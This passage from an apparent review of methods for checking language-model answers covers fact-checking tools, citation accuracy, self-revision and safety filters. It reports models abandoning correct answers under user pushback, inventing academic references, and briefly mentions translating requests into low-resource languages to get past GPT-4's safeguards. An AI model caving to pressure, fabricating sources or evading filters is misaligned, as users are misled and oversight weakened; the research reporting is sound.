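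The effect on accuracy depends on who is objecting. The model from the earlier example is right 80% of the time. When challenged, it abandons 10% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones. If a well-informed user challenges only the wrong answers, accuracy rises to $0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.30 = 86\%$. If a misinformed user challenges only the right ones, it falls to $0.80 \times 0.90 = 72\%$. A model that changes its answers easily when challenged will therefore be less accurate for people who hold the misconception than for those who already know the answer.

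Pressure can also undo the correction of toxic language. Liu and colleagues had Zephyr-7B revise its text over several rounds, but replaced the usual instruction with an immoral one in the second, fifth and eighth. Each time, the model's internal activity immediately shifted towards toxicity, no matter how many rounds of polite revision came before. The model was following the latest instruction, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did when Wang and colleagues told them to be rude.

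## Checking answers against outside evidence

Uncertainty scores, consistency checks and self-correction all rely on what a language model has already learned. If a model has firmly learned something false, it will tend to state it confidently, repeat it when asked again and confirm it when asked to check. A second model helps only if it hasn't learned the same falsehood.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often language models repeat the same error when asked a question again. They put trivia and science questions to Qwen and Llama models of several sizes, and sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. So as models improve,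 comparing repeated samples catches a smaller share of their errors.

Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The second result is almost true by definition, because a wrong answer with zero entropy can't rank as more doubtful than a right one. The results for other scores are more informative. On self-consistent errors, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75, and probes trained on the same set of questions had 0.75 to 0.86. A model's internal activity therefore contains some trace of self-consistent errors, but a weaker one than for other errors, and only people with access to the model's weights can look for it.

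### Splitting an answer into claims

Software can compare an answer with evidence from outside the model. It splits the answer into claims, retrieves documents about each one, and has a language model judge whether the documents support the claim.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) first did this with human checkers. Three commercial systems wrote biographies of 183 people, and the checkers compared each "atomic fact", a short statement containing one piece of information, with Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. InstructGPT scored 42%, ChatGPT 58% and PerplexityAI, which searched the web, 71%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. The score does not penalize omissions, so a model can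 raise it by writing less.

Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also tried language models as judges. When ChatGPT checked the claims in biographies it had written, without outside text, it accepted 90% of them. With Wikipedia passages in its prompt, it accepted 65%, much closer to the 58% that human checkers accepted. Most of its remaining errors were unsupported claims it had accepted.

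SAFE, a method from 2024, checks claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. According to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), for each claim a model writes a search query, reads the short extracts that Google returns, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches it decides whether the results support the claim.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, compared both methods with their own, BAFE, on 786 facts from biographies. Three people with full internet access judged the same facts, and their majority view served as the standard.

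| Method | Evidence for each claim | Agreement with people | Cost per text | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | Five Google searches | 84% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then one Google search if needed | 89% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

FActScore often rejected true claims because the one Wikipedia page it checked didn't mention them. For example, Wikipedia's article on the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't name the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, so FActScore rejected the correct statement that Taylor Hackford directed it. BAFE avoids many such mistakes by searching Google for every claim that Wikipedia doesn't support. It saves money by not searching for the rest, but this means it doesn't catch false claims that pass the Wikipedia check.

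SAFE searched five times as often as BAFE and still agreed less with people. Zhao and colleagues found that many of its results were duplicates and that extracts without context could mislead the judge. Fan and colleagues make the same criticism. A true claim may look unsupported because the evidence is in a table further down the page, and an ambiguous extract may seem to confirm a false one.

### Results with current search

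Fan and colleagues built a judge that fetches full documents, including PDFs. They wrote 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, had another model ask follow-up questions, and told the models under test to cite their sources. Outside programming, a claim failed if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. One model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper it cited is real, but it describes SimpleQA as requiring questions whose answers don't change over time.

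In Fan and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best, but about 30% of its claims still failed, compared with about 60% without search. GPT-5 with search answers 95% of SimpleQA questions correctly. The results are compatible because each SimpleQA question asks for one short, well-documented answer, while Fan and colleagues asked for detail on difficult subjects.

The automated judge agreed with human checkers on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%. This comparison covered only about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, so the judge's accuracy in law or medicine is less certain.

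Errors also became more common later in a conversation, which Fan and colleagues attribute to earlier mistakes carrying over. Zhao and colleagues found little carryover within a single answer. When they planted a wrong birth date in the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies, the later sentences were about as accurate as before. A follow-up question that assumes a mistake is true may lead to more errors than the mistake alone.

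### Whether the cited page supports the claim

Citation accuracy measures whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. If a chatbot repeats a false story from the Pravda network and links to it, the citation is accurate. A chatbot can also give a true answer but cite a page that doesn't support it. Readers need accurate citations to check answers for themselves.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found that the share of academic references that were made up ranged from 11% for GPT-5 mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two GPT-5 models tested gave far fewer references than the others, so they may have done better partly by citing more selectively.

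In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with links. Software paired each claim with its link and fetched the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | Link worked | Page was relevant | Page supported the claim |
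|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

Nearly all of Haiku's links worked, probably because they came from searches, although it had the worst record for made-up academic references. But a working link to a page about the right subject is little evidence that the page contains the claim. Newer models were not reliably better, since Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

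When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6. The links remained relevant throughout, so the models seem to have found suitable pages and then mixed up what was on them. The figures at the 2-call limit may rest on few citations, because a model that searches only twice has little to cite.

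These percentages are probably too low. When a link came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every earlier sentence without its own link, even if it was intended only for the last sentence. The judge also counted claims as unsupported when it was uncertain.

Other studies give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports citation accuracy ranging from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search on the 100 research tasks in *DeepResearch Bench* (2025). Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same benchmark, so the difference between their figures and these must come largely from the models and the marking. *DeepTRACE* (2025) put the citation accuracy of three AI search engines at 40% to 68%. In most of the studies, giving more citations didn't mean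 giving more accurate ones. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave by far the most supported citations, about 111 per report, but Perplexity's were more accurate.

In 2023, Min and colleagues found that citations were almost no help in telling true sentences from false ones. PerplexityAI attached a citation to 36% of the sentences that Wikipedia supported and 38% of those it didn't.

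To test whether a claim is true, a checker needs better sources than the model used. A fact-checker that searches the same web may find the same Pravda article and confirm the story. FActScore avoids this problem by using a source chosen in advance, Wikipedia, but its results are only as reliable as Wikipedia. For example, PerplexityAI repeated the text of one Wikipedia article, which credited a film with bringing the Indian producer Sajid Nadiadwala various awards as a new director, while a table showed only one award.

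### Revising with evidence

A model can also use a fact-check to revise its answer. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) added outside information to the loop of answer, critique and revision. For factual questions, the model writes a search query, reads up to 400 characters from the top page on Google, and may search again. It then critiques its answer against what it found and writes a new one, for up to three rounds.

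To see how much the searches contributed, they also ran the loop with evidence that the model made up from memory. The table gives the share of ChatGPT's answers that exactly matched a correct one, on 500 questions from each set.

| Questions | First answer | Vote among ten answers | Revised without search | Revised with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions from Google searches | 51.8% | 52.6% | 55.2% | 62.0% |
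| Trivia | 72.9% | 75.4% | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32.7% | 35.8% | 33.1% | 40.3% |

Search accounted for most of the gain on the first and last sets. On trivia, a simple vote did just as well, probably because ChatGPT could already answer many of the questions.

Gou and colleagues also ran a version that used the answer key to revise only wrong answers. It scored 69.6% on the ambiguous questions, compared with 62.0% without the key. The difference is roughly the share of all answers that ChatGPT changed from right to wrong. ChatGPT corrected about 37% of its wrong answers, but it also made about 15% of its right answers wrong, even with search results. At those rates, revision would lower the accuracy of any model that got more than about 71% of answers right at first.

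For toxicity, the outside check was Perspective instead of Google. After each draft, the software gave ChatGPT the draft's score and worst category, for example "39% toxicity of insult", and ChatGPT tried again until the score fell below 10% or it had done four rounds. On 1,000 harmless prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, the share with at least one toxic continuation out of 25 fell from 19.2% to 4.0%. When ChatGPT scored its own drafts instead, the share rose slightly, from 19.2% to 22.3%.

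In Krishna's work, GPT-3.5 made its text less toxic without any scores, but Krishna told it in every round to write a less toxic sentence. Here, ChatGPT had to identify a draft as toxic before changing it.

The fall to 4.0% warrants some caution. Perspective both guided the revisions and graded them, so the result wouldn't reveal Perspective's known errors, such as missing politely worded prejudice. A fairer test would have had human judges, or at least a different classifier, grade the final revisions.

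### Filtering inputs and outputs

Many developers surround the model with filters that block text instead of revising it. An input filter checks the user's request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes three open tools for this. Llama Guard checks both requests and answers against the developer's written definitions. Nvidia's NeMo compares a request with stored examples and follows a script written for the closest match. Guardrails AI checks whether an answer meets a written specification and, if it doesn't, prompts the model to try again, much as CRITIC does.

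Dong and colleagues give no error rates for these tools, and complain that nobody had thoroughly studied whether they were good enough. A hypothetical example shows which rates a developer would need. Of 10,000 answers, 50 are abusive, and a filter blocks 90% of the abusive answers and, by mistake, 1% of the harmless ones. It blocks 45 abusive answers and about 100 harmless ones, so more than two thirds of what it blocks is harmless. The other 5 abusive answers get through. If hostile instructions made half of the answers abusive, the same filter would let 500 through.

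Adding an input filter would help most if it and the existing filter made different mistakes. If each missed 10% of abuse independently, only 1% would get past both. But a request in a language that neither filter handles well could pass both. Dong and colleagues cite a study that got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating English requests into languages with little training text. They also found that biased jokes that looked harmless could get through.

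A filter that sees only the text is of little use against falsehood, because it has no evidence to compare the answer with.

### Checking only the doubtful answers

Fact-checking every answer is slow and expensive, so a developer might use an uncertainty score to choose which ones to check. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are false, and the score flags 150 answers, 60 of them false. If the software fact-checks only those 150, even a perfect fact-check leaves 40 false answers among the other 850, or 4.7%. These errors had low uncertainty scores, so a reader has the least reason to suspect them.

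Because no fact-check is perfect, the last two rows of the table assume one that catches 85% of false answers and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. The costs are based on BAFE's price of about 7 cents per text and exclude the uncertainty score.

| Fact-check | Answers checked | False answers left | True answers rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, flagged answers only | 150 | 40 | 0 | $10 |
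| Perfect, all answers | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | $67 |
| Imperfect, flagged answers only | 150 | 49 | 9 | $10 |
| Imperfect, all answers | 1,000 | 15 | 90 | $67 |

With an imperfect fact-check, checking everything removes far more false answers but also rejects ten times as many true ones.

An uncertainty score that costs more than 5.7 cents per answer would cancel the saving of $57 per 1,000 answers. A score based on token probabilities costs almost nothing. Semantic entropy requires generating ten answers to every question, which could use up the saving if the answers are long. At SAFE's price, checking everything would cost $493 and checking only the flagged answers would cost $74, a much larger saving of $419.

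Tan and colleagues' results suggest that this arrangement will become less useful as models improve. If a better model made only 30 errors that the score can flag but still made 40 confident ones, all 40 would still get through. A developer can at least estimate the number of missed errors by fact-checking a random sample of the unflagged answers. In the example, a sample of 50 would contain about two false answers.

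Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested a similar arrangement in which a person checks the answers. AI agents read patients' records and answered questions such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence, which determined whether the system accepted the answer or sent it to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, the system had to send clinicians 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet's. The two agents were almost equally accurate, so the difference probably comes from how well their stated confidence picked out their errors.

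Both shares are large for such a small improvement. If clinicians never erred, reviewing about 13% of Sonnet's cases at random would raise the average to 76%. Chatrath and colleagues required statistical evidence, from new cases, that the system met the target, which probably explains part of the gap.

Requiring a second check to agree removes false acceptances but adds false rejections, so it helps only when the first check is too lenient. In Min and colleagues' study, a small Llama model with Wikipedia passages accepted too many of ChatGPT's facts and put ChatGPT's score at 75% instead of 58%. When the researchers counted a fact as supported only if a second, statistical method also accepted it, the estimate fell to 59%. For PerplexityAI's more accurate biographies, the Llama model's estimate of 72% was almost exactly right, and the extra requirement lowered it to 62%.

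Tan and colleagues tried to catch the confident errors themselves by showing a model's answer to a second model and training a probe on the second model's internal activity. They combined the two probes' scores as

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_1 + \lambda\,s_2$$

where $s_1$ comes from the model that gave the answer, $s_2$ from the second model, and $\lambda$ is the weight that worked best on practice questions. For self-consistent errors by a small Qwen model on science questions, the first model's probe had an AUROC of 0.825. A much larger Llama model's probe had 0.874, and the two together 0.879. With a large Qwen model as the second one, the best $\lambda$ was 1, so the first model's probe added nothing.

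The method works because different models have often learned different falsehoods. A large Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which a medium-sized Qwen model made self-consistent errors. Kim and colleagues found a higher rate, with two models choosing the same wrong option 60% of the time, but they counted only questions that both models got wrong, and multiple-choice questions offer few wrong options. Where two models have learned the same myth, the second model's probe may miss it too, so the developer still needs a document that refutes it.
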